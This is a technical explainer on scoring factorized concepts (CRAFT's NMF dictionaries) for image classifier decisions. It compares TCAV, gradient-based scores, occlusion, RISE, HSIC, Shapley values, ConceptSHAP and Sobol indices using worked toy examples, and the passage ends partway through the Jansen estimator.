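# Estimating the importance of factorized concepts for a classifier's decisions

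## What is a factorized concept, and why must its importance be estimated?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through a series of layers, each turning one long list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers have no labels, and reading them directly gives little idea why the network classified a given photograph as a "shovel". Concept-based explanation methods describe these numbers in terms of recurring visual themes, such as fur, wheels or grass. A factorized concept is a theme that an algorithm finds without anyone having to supply it in advance. The algorithm uses matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of intermediate numbers by the product of two smaller tables.

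An attribution heatmap, the older kind of explanation, colours the pixels that most affect a class score. It shows where the score came from, but any region has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the heatmap doesn't show which of these mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with a picture of the "man on the moon" that a ResNet50, a common image network, misclassified as a shovel. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, identifies concepts as well as their locations. For the astronaut, it returned dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants of the sort people wear to clear a driveway. Ranking dirt and ski pants above the other concepts as grounds for "shovel" takes a separate computation from extracting them, and it can go wrong even when the extraction goes well.

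### Encoder, head and logits

Both computations first split the network in two at some layer. The first part, the encoder g, maps an image x to an activation a = g(x), a vector of p numbers. The second part, the head h, maps the activation to the class scores, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)). These scores are logits, the raw values that a final softmax function would turn into probabilities. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) remove the softmax before computing explanations. This is convenient because the probability of one class also changes when the logit of another class changes.

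Where the cut falls decides how complicated the head is. At the penultimate layer, the last one before the final linear map, only a weighted sum remains:

logit = a · w + b

Here w is the weight vector of the class and b is its bias. In a standard ResNet50 the activation at this point has 2,048 entries, but this example uses three. With a = (10, 4, 8), w = (1, 2, −2) and b = 1, the logit is 10 + 8 − 16 + 1 = 3. If the network is cut at an earlier layer, the head contains nonlinear layers and no such formula holds.

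The factorization also requires activations that are never negative. Many networks meet this requirement because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The *CRAFT* page in the documentation for Xplique, a software library that includes the method, warns users to check for negative activations.

### Which images go in

CRAFT explains one class at a time. To explain "shovel", it gathers the images that the network classifies as "shovel", whatever their true label. If the network classifies some images of astronauts as "shovel", those images belong in the set, because the aim is to explain what the network treats as a shovel. Keeping only the correctly classified images would remove the errors that an explanation should expose. CRAFT's official PyPI page recommends using at least 500 images.

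CRAFT factorizes crops of images instead of whole images because a photograph usually contains several things. An earlier method, ACE, described by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, split each image into irregular segments at three resolutions and grouped the segments by their activations. An irregular segment does not fill a rectangular frame, so the rest of the frame has to be filled in, and Fel and colleagues object that the filler value can leave artifacts in the activations. They cut plain crops and resize them to the network's input size, reasoning that modern training already includes cropped images. Xplique's default crop is 64 pixels wide.

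Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, point out that cropping random squares of a fixed size ignores the network's activations, so the crops may break up something that the network treats as a whole, or select background that plays no part in the prediction. They instead use the activations to select three to eight patches per image. Background concepts are less of a problem if a later step correctly gives them low scores, though this makes the method rely more on that step. Broken-up concepts are harder to fix because no scoring rule can rejoin the pieces.

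A convolutional network produces a grid of vectors for each crop, one per position. Before the factorization, CRAFT averages these into a single vector of p numbers per crop, a step known as global average pooling. Grass in the top corner of a crop then counts the same as grass in the bottom corner. But the pooled vector no longer records where anything was, so CRAFT has to recover locations separately.

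### From activations to a dictionary

Stack the n pooled activations as the rows of a matrix G, with n rows and p columns. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices, U with n rows and k columns and V with p rows and k columns, that solve

minimize ½ ‖G − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, so the quantity to minimize is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries of the matrix. Each column of V is a concept vector v_i, a direction in activation space, and V as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of U holds the concept coefficients of one crop. Written out for a single crop, the approximation is

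a ≈ u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_k v_k

The user chooses the number of concepts k, which is far smaller than n or p. Fel and colleagues used 25 in their experiments, and Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) use 10 per class in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. Bianchi and colleagues note that asking NMF for one more concept may change all the other vectors in the dictionary as well as adding a new one.

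The non-negativity constraints make the concepts easier to interpret. Concepts can only add to an activation and never cancel one another, so each tends to represent a part of what is in the crop. Alternatives such as k-means and principal component analysis (PCA) lose this benefit, because k-means allows each crop only one concept and PCA allows subtraction. NMF returns vectors without names, so a person has to interpret them. For example, someone who looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for v_i and sees mostly turf might label it "grass".

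The dictionary is also not unique. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known, so solvers alternate between improving U with V fixed and improving V with U fixed until they reach a local minimum. Fel and colleagues observed low variance between runs, but they concede that nothing guarantees it.

Once the dictionary is fixed, a new image needs only half of this work. Its coefficients are the solution of a non-negative least squares problem:

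minimize ½ ‖a − uVᵀ‖² subject to u ≥ 0

This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose a dictionary contains three concepts, A, B and C, with vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The activation (10, 4, 8) from above then has coefficients 2, 1 and 4, because 2(1, 1, 0) + 1(0, 2, 0) + 4(2, 0, 2) = (10, 4, 8). Real activations seldom fit exactly. For (10, 0, 8), an exact fit would need a coefficient of −1 for concept B, which the constraint rules out. The best permitted coefficients are roughly 0.67, 0 and 4.33. The resulting reconstruction differs from the activation by about 0.67 in every entry, and this difference is the residual.

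### Presence is not importance

The NMF objective contains the activations, the coefficients and the dictionary, but not the head. Replacing the head with one that sorted images by a completely different rule would not change the concepts NMF returns for the same crops. The dictionary therefore describes what the encoder passes on, but gives no information about what the head does with it.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. A grass concept may help greatly in reconstructing the photograph's activation, even though the network would have predicted "St Bernard" without it. The toy weights show how this can happen. A concept vector (2, 1, 2) changes the logit by 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 per unit, so the concept has no effect on the logit, however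 large its coefficient in an image.

Ghorbani and colleagues found cases of this kind in Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, yet their scores rated it unimportant for the class, whereas the lettering "Police" was important. For basketball the most important concept was the players' jerseys and not the ball. When they inspected 50 training images of basketball, 48 contained a jersey. So asphalt and jerseys were both nearly always there, and only the jerseys mattered to the score. Frequency could not have told them apart. (The verdicts come from an importance estimator too, and are only as good as that estimator.)

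Plausibility is no better a guide to importance than frequency. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACE* that NMF favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that these need not be the directions that separate one class from another. For the class "rabbit" in a ResNet-34, the top concept was the head with CRAFT's dictionary but the fur of the body with theirs. Most people would have guessed the head, but their guess isn't evidence of what the classifier uses. *FACE* changes the factorization by adding a penalty when the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions. The concepts still have to be scored afterwards, and *FACE*, like CRAFT, does this with Sobol indices, which measure a concept's share in the variation of the output.

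What, then, would it mean for a concept to be important? Ghorbani and colleagues propose that its presence be necessary for the correct prediction of the images in a class. That is a demanding standard, and an all-or-nothing one, so most later work uses graded scores. With a linear head there is an obvious candidate. Zhang and colleagues write the logit as a sum of concept terms, a term for the residual, and the bias. Leaving the residual aside,

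logit = u_1 (v_1 · w) + … + u_k (v_k · w) + b

The product v_i · w is the effect of one unit of the concept on the logit, and u_i (v_i · w) is the concept's contribution.

A concept's importance also depends on which output one wants to explain. Visser and colleagues looked at beagles and English foxhounds, two breeds that their network often confused. One concept ranked high for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. Another concept from the beagle dictionary pushed the network's output towards foxhound. A concept that raises both logits equally explains why the picture got a high beagle score, but not why that score was higher than the foxhound score.

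### One image or a whole class

A concept's contribution is specific to one image because the coefficients are. This local importance can differ sharply from global importance, which is the concept's importance for the class as a whole. The astronaut example shows why both are needed. A global ranking shows which concepts usually matter for "shovel", but local importance is needed to explain why the classifier got this particular image wrong.

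The simplest way to turn local scores into global ones is to average them over many images. If the head is linear, a concept that supports a class in one image cannot count against it in another, because coefficients are never negative and v_i · w is constant. Its contributions therefore don't cancel in the average. But the average hides how much a concept's contribution varies between images. A concept that contributes modestly everywhere can have the same average as one that is decisive in a few images and absent from the rest.

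The 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues divides global importance into two quantities. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is how often the network classifies those images correctly. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the samples. When a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important concept instead, the network was right only 40% of the time. A single ranking for the class would put the peel first but would not show this low reliability.

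### Three concepts and one logit

In the earlier example, the image has activation (10, 4, 8), the weights are (1, 2, −2) and the bias is 1. The residual is zero, so the three concepts and the bias account for the whole logit.

| Concept | Coefficient | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2 | −8 |

The contributions add up to 2, and the bias brings the logit to 3.

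Concept C has the largest coefficient, but that by itself means little, because doubling the length of its vector would reduce the coefficient to 2 without changing the activation or the logit. The effect per unit depends on the same arbitrary choice of scale, so rescaling could also change concept B's lead in that column. Rescaling does not change the contributions, but concept C has the largest contribution in size and pushes the logit down, while concept A pushes it up the most. The table therefore does not settle which concept matters most, even though every number in it is known exactly and the head is as simple as possible.

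## How do gradients, removal and Shapley values score a concept?

When the head is linear, a concept's contribution can be calculated from its coefficient and the class weights with one multiplication. When the head is nonlinear, a concept's effect may depend on how much of it is already present and on which other concepts accompany it. Researchers therefore estimate the effect by changing one or more coefficients, either slightly or all the way to zero, and recording how the output changes. Estimators differ in the change they make, so they produce different rankings even for concepts A, B and C above, where the head is fully known.

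### The slope along a concept vector

The oldest of these scores is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for concepts that a person supplies. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept vector is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The rest of the method works the same way if a vector v_i from a factorization replaces this one.

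The score starts from a directional derivative. If h(a) now stands for the logit of one class,

S_i(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [h(a + εv_i) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v_i

S_i(x) is the slope of the logit in the direction of concept i. If S_i(x) = 3, adding 0.01 of the concept vector to the activation raises the logit by about 0.03. By the chain rule, S_i(x) is also the derivative of h(uVᵀ) with respect to the coefficient u_i, as long as the concepts reconstruct the activation exactly.

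Kim and colleagues turn the slopes into one number for the class:

TCAV score = (class images with S_i(x) > 0) / (all class images)

A score of 0.8 means that a little more of the concept would raise the logit in 80% of the images. The score uses only the sign of each slope, so an image where the concept barely affects the logit counts as much as one where it affects it strongly. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, they test whether the concept's vector is meaningful by retraining it against new random images, typically 500 times. They accept the concept only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5.

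ACE uses TCAV to rank the clusters of segments it finds, so the importance scores for asphalt and basketball jerseys are TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues computed them at mixed_8, an intermediate layer of Inception-V3, and note that any other importance score could replace TCAV.

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the derivative but drops the count. Its weight for a concept is the average slope over many activations:

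weight_i = average over a of [h(a + εv_i) − h(a − εv_i)] / (2ε), for a very small ε

Fel and colleagues (2023) describe ICE as using the TCAV score, but that score and the average slope can lead to opposite conclusions. If nine images have a slope of 0.1 and a tenth has a slope of −5, the TCAV score is 0.9, which suggests that the concept supports the class, while the average slope is −0.41, which suggests that it counts against the class.

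With a linear head, the gradient ∇h(a) equals w for every image, so the slope along concept i is always v_i · w. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that the TCAV score is therefore 1 if v_i · w is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever the images. For concepts A, B and C, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. TCAV thus sorts concepts into two groups but cannot rank those within a group. ICE's weight becomes the constant v_i · w, which is 3, 4 and −2 for the same concepts. Users of TCAV may still see values such as 0.7 at this layer if they average over retrained vectors, but the fraction then reflects uncertainty about the vector rather than variation between images.

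Counting signs is also unreliable when a concept has almost no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that collecting more example pictures makes the concept vector more stable, but may not make the score more stable. If the true slope is near zero, even the smallest remaining error in the vector can flip its sign, so the result stays random. They replace each yes-or-no value with Φ(αS_i(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply it rises. A slope near zero then counts as about one half, and a very large α brings back the original score. With α = 0.25, concepts A, B and C get about 0.77, 0.84 and 0.31. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings of α, one of which makes the score the probability that the true slope is positive. This probability is useful, but it can be high even when the effect is tiny, because it measures only confidence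 in the sign.

If all three vectors have length 1, as Kim and colleagues require of theirs, the slopes become 2.12 for A, 2.00 for B and −0.71 for C, so B no longer has the largest slope. Unit length makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the slope still doesn't account for how much of each concept the image contains.

### From slopes to contributions

Multiplying the slope by the coefficient takes account of that amount and removes the dependence on length. The result is gradient times input:

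score_i = u_i × ∂h(uVᵀ)/∂u_i

In the example, this score equals each concept's contribution (6, 4 and −8). A concept absent from the image scores zero, no matter how steep its slope is. Fel and colleagues took this score and six others from methods that rate pixels and applied them to concept coefficients.

Gradient times input can fail badly when the head is nonlinear. Suppose the output is min(u, 1), where u is the concept's coefficient. In an image with u = 2, the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though removing the concept would lower the output from 1 to 0.

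Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline u⁰, here zero for every concept, and runs in a straight line to the image's own coefficients:

score_i = (u_i − u⁰_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂u_i evaluated at u⁰ + t(u − u⁰) dt

In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the coefficient 2 gives a score of 1, the full amount the output drops when the concept is removed. With several concepts, the scores add up to the output for the image minus the output at the baseline. Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 evenly spaced points. With a linear head, the slope is constant along the path, so the scores are again 6, 4 and −8.

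SmoothGrad averages slopes too, but only close to the image:

score_i = average over δ of ∂h((u + δ)Vᵀ)/∂u_i

Here δ is random normal noise, and Fel and colleagues draw 30 samples of it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over the samples smooths a jagged slope, but it doesn't help with min(u, 1) at u = 2, because the noise would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to reach the part where the function rises. SmoothGrad also depends on vector length, as the plain gradient does. Noise of this size is small relative to a coefficient of 4 but large relative to one of 0.05, and it can make an absent concept's coefficient negative, which NMF never does.

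VarGrad uses the same noisy samples but takes the variance of the slopes instead of their average. A high value means that the concept's effect changes quickly near the image, not necessarily that the effect is large. With a linear head the slopes don't vary, so every concept scores zero.

### Removing concepts

Occlusion does without gradients. It sets one coefficient to zero, leaves the others alone, and takes the change in output as the score:

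score_i = h(uVᵀ) − h(u′Vᵀ), where u′ is u with u_i = 0

Without concept A, the logit in the example falls from 3 to −3. Without B it falls to −1, and without C it rises to 11. The scores are therefore 6, 4 and −8. For 25 concepts, occlusion takes 26 runs of the head, which needs little compute because the encoder does not have to run again.

RISE changes all the coefficients at once. It multiplies them by a random mask m, with entries between 0 and 1, and records the average output when concept i is fully present:

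score_i = average of h((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ), given m_i = 1

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For concept A, the other two contributions shrink by half on average, so the score is 1 + 6 + ½(4 − 8) = 5. B scores 4 and C scores −2. These scores include the bias and half of the other concepts' contributions, so they don't measure how much each concept adds to the logit. The differences between scores are also half as large as those between contributions. Ranking the concepts by score still gives the same order as ranking them by signed contribution.

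HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence. Fel and colleagues switch concepts on and off with N random binary masks and compute

score_i = Tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

The matrix K records how similar each pair of masks is with respect to concept i, L records how similar the corresponding outputs are, and H, which is unrelated to the head, subtracts the averages. The score is high when masks that are similar with respect to the concept also tend to produce similar outputs. Similarity is defined by the kernels, the functions that fill K and L. With linear kernels, the score is the squared covariance between the concept's presence and the output. If each concept is present half the time and there are many masks, the scores are about 2.25 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. C ranks first because HSIC cannot be negative, so strong evidence against a class scores as highly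 as strong evidence for it.

| Score | A | B | C | Order from highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tied, then C |
| Gradient, ICE weight, SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | −2 | B, A, C |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 6 | 4 | −8 | A, B, C |
| RISE | 5 | 4 | −2 | A, B, C |
| HSIC with linear kernels | 2.25 | 1 | 4 | C, A, B |

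The rankings disagree partly because the right order depends on what the reader wants to know. Sorting by signed contribution shows what supports the class and puts A first, while sorting by absolute size shows what moves the logit most and puts C first. Neither purpose justifies putting B first, as the plain gradient does. CRAFT's Sobol indices also come from randomly scaled coefficients, but they measure shares of the output's variance.

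### When one concept can replace another

All the contributions in the example are separate terms of a sum. A nonlinear head can combine concepts in other ways, and then removing them one at a time can mislead. Imagine a classifier that recognizes a police van from either the lettering or the lights on the roof, with

output = max(u_1, u_2)

and an image in which both coefficients are 1. Removing the lettering leaves the output at 1 because of the lights. Removing the lights leaves it at 1 because of the lettering. Occlusion gives both concepts zero, although the output would fall to zero if both disappeared.

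Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players, avoid this result. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output when added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. Here, the first concept added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each concept is first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half.

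Half each is a sensible division of the credit, but it hides the fact that either concept would have been enough. Two other heads give exactly the same Shapley values for this image:

| Output | Occlusion score of each concept | Shapley value of each concept |
|---|---|---|
| max(u_1, u_2): either is enough | 0 | ½ |
| (u_1 + u_2)/2: the effects add up | ½ | ½ |
| min(u_1, u_2): both are necessary | 1 | ½ |

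Occlusion distinguishes the three cases, and its zeros correctly show that removing either concept alone has no effect. The only error would be to conclude from them that neither concept matters. Calculating both scores takes more compute, but each gives information that the other doesn't.

Integrated gradients can behave oddly here as well. If the second coefficient drops from 1 to 0.99, the first is always slightly larger along the straight path from zero, so the first concept gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The Shapley values barely change, to 0.505 and 0.495. A small difference in coefficients shouldn't decide which of two nearly interchangeable concepts gets all the credit.

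With a linear head, this kind of redundancy cannot occur in the logit, but it can occur in the predicted class, since either of two concepts may be enough to make the correct class's logit the largest. This matters for the best-known use of Shapley values on concepts, because that method measures each concept's contribution to accuracy.

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) propose ConceptSHAP in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They begin with a whole set of concepts S and ask how well the classifier could do if it had only the information in that set. For each image, they measure how closely parts of the activation align with each concept vector. A small neural network then turns these measurements back into an activation, which goes through the original head. The completeness of the set is

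η(S) = (best accuracy from the concepts in S − chance) / (accuracy of the original classifier − chance)

A classifier of 50 animal species might have an accuracy of 90%, where chance is 2%. If predictions from the concepts alone were 72% accurate, the concepts' completeness would be (0.72 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.80.

ConceptSHAP divides this number among the k concepts:

s_i = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

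The second bracket is the gain in completeness when concept i joins the set S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Yeh and colleagues justify the formula by showing that no other score satisfies four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that bring the same gain to every set get the same score.
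- Dummy: a concept that never brings any gain gets zero.
- Additivity: for a weighted sum of two completeness measures, the scores are the same weighted sum.

The axioms determine how to divide the total, but they don't establish that completeness is the right total to divide, and the choice of total greatly affects the scores. Yeh and colleagues consider a model whose output is the exclusive or (XOR) of several independent concepts, each present half the time. Knowing all but one of the concepts predicts the output no better than chance, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1. Each concept is last equally often, so with two concepts each gets one half. Yeh and colleagues use this case to criticize TCAV, whose slopes can miss such nonlinear relationships. But if the same formula is used to divide the model's output for a single image that contains both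 concepts, each gets a Shapley value of zero. The first concept added raises the output from 0 to 1, the second lowers it back to 0, and each concept is first half the time, so its contributions average to zero.

Their experiment on film reviews shows how far completeness can be from a push on the output. They explained a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, using four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. The first contained direct abuse, with frequent words such as "worst" and "awful", and scored 0.280. The second contained milder complaints and scored higher, at 0.306. Yeh and colleagues then appended typical phrases for each concept to the test reviews. The average prediction, originally 0.516, fell to 0.103 with the phrases from the first concept and only to 0.364 with those from the second. They suggest that the milder concept helps to detect weakly negative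 reviews that the first would miss. On this reading, the first concept has the stronger effect when present, while the second adds more information across the dataset. (The four published scores add up to 0.90 and not 0.97, so they satisfy the efficiency axiom only approximately.)

Completeness also depends on the true labels, so it gives no credit to a concept for leading the network to a wrong answer, as when it called the astronaut a shovel. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) replace the true labels with the classifier's own predictions when they analyse the method. That seems the better choice for explaining a classifier. Yeh and colleagues also offer a version for a single class, which measures accuracy only on images of that class, but it still uses the true labels to select those images.

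Feng and colleagues also argue that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, whereas TCAV measures whether it is necessary. For example, "member of the cat family" is necessary for a classifier that recognizes cheetahs, and "cheetah" is sufficient for one that recognizes members of the cat family. The link between TCAV and necessity is weaker than this suggests. Feng and colleagues prove it only for the average slope at the last layer, not for the original fraction, and they measure necessity by how strongly the concept is present in images that the classifier assigns to the class. By that measure asphalt would be close to necessary for a police van, although Ghorbani and colleagues found it unimportant. To keep the error below 0.1, the proof requires every activation that the classifier assigns to the class to point within about three degrees of the class weights.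 Presence and slope then have to agree, but few real classes are likely to be so uniform.

The main practical obstacle to Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. The sum runs over every subset of concepts, and 25 concepts have 33,554,432 subsets. Under the definition of completeness, each subset also needs its own best network for turning concepts back into activations. Yeh and colleagues had 53 concepts in their experiment on animals, too many for a full calculation, so they used KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression.

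Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, reduce the computation by leaving out most of the combinations. Their method, CONE-SHAP, divides each image into segments and considers each segment only in combination with those that are next to it or resemble it, so the number of calculations grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of segments. They illustrate why combinations matter with guitar strings, which don't let the model distinguish a guitar from a violin without the body of the instrument. CONE-SHAP scores each image first and then averages the scores over the class, so it measures both local and global importance. The method assumes that distant, dissimilar parts of an image don't interact much, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may slightly break the Shapley properties.

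### How noisy are the gradients?

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues reject TCAV's derivative because neural networks have noisy gradients. A gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of an activation, and it may be quite different a short distance away. They conclude that the TCAV score becomes noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

At the penultimate layer the objection has no force, because the slope there is the same for every image.

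The evidence is mixed for scores a few layers earlier. Aslam and colleagues compared TCAV scores at the penultimate layer with scores at earlier layers, across four network architectures and five datasets that included text. They define agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. Agreement stayed mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back and declined gradually with distance. If a concept scores 1 at the penultimate layer, an agreement of 0.75 means that the slope at the earlier layer was not positive for a quarter of the images. In the same example, choosing the sign of each image's slope by coin toss would still give an agreement of about 0.5.

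*Explaining Explainability* (2024) measures how consistently the significant TCAV scores for a concept and a class point in the same direction across layers, rather than comparing the exact scores. Over the last eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, the average consistency was 0.868, but 13 of the 96 pairs of concept and class fell below 0.5, including 7 below 0.2. For most pairs, then, the choice among these layers would not change whether the concept seems to help or hurt the class, but for a few it would. The measure leaves out scores that fail the significance test, so it may understate the inconsistency.

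Neither result isolates noise in the gradient. Each layer has its own concept vector, and stripes may actually play a different role in each layer. Some of the instability also comes from fitting the vectors. Aslam and colleagues found that repeated runs varied much less when they replaced the usual support vector machine with SignalCAV, which computes the vector from the covariance between activations and concept labels. Changing how the vector is fitted does not change the head's gradients, so the gradients cannot have been the only source of the instability.

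Averaging over many activations, as ICE does, should reduce any remaining noise, but it doesn't help when explaining a single image. The objection therefore matters most for local scores at early layers. CRAFT goes back to earlier layers to split concepts that are hard to understand into parts, which is a practical reason for it to use a score without gradients.

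## How does CRAFT use Sobol indices to score a concept?

CRAFT scores a concept by its total Sobol index instead of a gradient. It repeatedly weakens all of an image's concepts by random amounts and records how the logit varies. A concept's index is the share of that variation it contributes to, alone or together with other concepts. Fel and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to know which concept has the greatest effect on the output, and sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, already deals with such questions.

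### From a random mask to a logit

CRAFT draws a mask M = (M_1, …, M_k), whose entries are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It multiplies each coefficient by its entry, rebuilds the activation from the scaled coefficients, and runs the head:

Y = h((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ)

A mask entry of 1 leaves a concept as it was, 0 removes it, and 0.3 keeps 30% of it. In the running example, concepts A, B and C have coefficients 2, 1 and 4. The mask (0.5, 1, 0.25) turns these into 1, 1 and 1, so the rebuilt activation is (3, 3, 2) and the logit rises from 3 to 3 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 6. Halving A lowers the logit by 3, but removing three quarters of C, which counts against the class, raises it by 6.

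The logit Y changes with the mask, and its variance over many masks is Var(Y). CRAFT then divides this variance among the concepts.

Masks can only weaken a concept, so one that is absent from the image scores zero, as it does with gradient times input.

### Dividing the variance

The division rests on the Hoeffding decomposition, which writes the output as a sum of terms that involve more and more concepts at a time:

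Y = f_∅ + Σ f_i(M_i) + Σ f_ij(M_i, M_j) + … + f_1…k(M_1, …, M_k)

The constant f_∅ is the average output. The term f_i is how much the expected output changes from that average once M_i is known. The term f_ij is the change from knowing both M_i and M_j that f_i and f_j don't already account for. There is one term for every subset of concepts. If the terms must also be uncorrelated, only one such decomposition exists, and the variances of its terms add up to Var(Y).

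Each set of concepts s then has a Sobol index, the variance of its own term as a share of the whole:

S_s = Var(f_s) / Var(Y)

These indices add up to 1. Two summaries matter in practice. The first-order index covers what a concept does by itself:

S_i = Var(E[Y | M_i]) / Var(Y)

The total index adds up the indices of every set that contains the concept:

S_i^T = Σ over s containing i of S_s = E[Var(Y | M_~i)] / Var(Y)

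Here M_~i is all the mask entries except M_i. The expression on the right corresponds to holding every other concept at a random level, varying concept i alone, measuring the resulting variance, and averaging it over many settings of the others. CRAFT reports the total index, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same derivation.

Suppose the output is M_1 × M_2, so the head responds only when both concepts are present. The mean output is 1/4 and the variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. Given M_1, the expected output is M_1/2, which has variance (1/4)(1/12) = 3/144, so the first-order index of M_1 is 3/7. By symmetry, M_2 has the same index. The interaction term (M_1 − ½)(M_2 − ½) has variance 1/144, so its index is 1/7. Each concept's total index is therefore 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7.

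The two total indices add up to 8/7 because both include the interaction, so total indices are unsuitable for a pie chart. The excess over 1 grows with the interaction, as the outputs below show. In the earlier examples both coefficients are 1, so the masks can stand for the coefficients.

| Output | First-order index of each concept | Total index of each concept | Sum of total indices |
|---|---|---|---|
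| (M_1 + M_2)/2: the effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| M_1 × M_2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| max(M_1, M_2): either is enough | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| min(M_1, M_2): both are necessary | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| M_1 + M_2 − 2M_1M_2: exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is the police van that the classifier recognizes by its lettering or its roof lights. Occlusion gave both concepts zero, and the total index gives each 0.6. For the exclusive or, dividing a single image's output by Shapley values gave both concepts zero, while the total index gives each the highest possible score. But the total index is the same whether either concept is enough or both are necessary, two cases that occlusion could distinguish. The two rows have to agree because replacing each mask entry by 1 minus itself turns max into 1 minus min and keeps a uniform mask uniform. A gap between the total and first-order index is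 evidence that concepts interact, but it doesn't show how.

### From chemistry to pixels to concepts

Sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. In 1973 researchers applied a variance-based version to networks of chemical reactions whose rates they knew only roughly. Ilya Sobol' published his indices in 1993, and Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli proposed the total index in 1996. Physicists and economists adopted the indices to find which inputs of a complicated simulation deserve attention.

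Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied Sobol indices to image classifiers in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, using regions of the image as the inputs. They laid an 11-by-11 grid over the image, drew a random number for each cell, and faded the cell towards a baseline colour by that amount. Each cell's total index set its brightness on a heatmap. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose inner layers are inaccessible.

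Image regions can affect a classifier jointly. Covering only one eye of a face, or only the mouth, may barely affect the classifier, while covering both changes a great deal. In a picture of a lynx in "Look at the Variance!", the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was visible too. The paper tested whether such interactions matter in general by greying out the pixels of 2,000 ImageNet images in order of estimated importance and measuring how fast the class score fell (a lower result is better). On a ResNet50V2, total indices, which include interactions, scored 0.121, and first-order indices, which leave them out, scored 0.170. Total indices also did better on three other networks. Interactions are apparently common enough that a score without them ranks the regions in the wrong order.

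CRAFT uses the same Sobol method but varies the k concept coefficients instead of the 121 cells. This makes the problem smaller, and fading a concept leaves no grey patch in the picture. Interactions may not matter as much between concepts as between pixels, because a pixel passes through the entire network and a concept passes only through the head.

### Estimating the index with a few hundred runs

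Computing all 33.6 million terms for 25 concepts is impractical, but the total index doesn't require them. The Jansen estimator, which Fel and colleagues describe as often considered one of the most efficient, approximates the index from differences in output between pairs of runs.

1. Draw two tables of masks, P and Q, each with N rows and k columns. A row is one mask, and N is the number of designs.
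2. For each concept i, make a third table R⁽ⁱ⁾ by copying P and replacing column i with column i of Q.
3. Run the head on every mask in all the tables.
4. Compute

S_i^T ≈ (1/2N) Σ_j [Y(P_j) − Y(R_j⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / V̂

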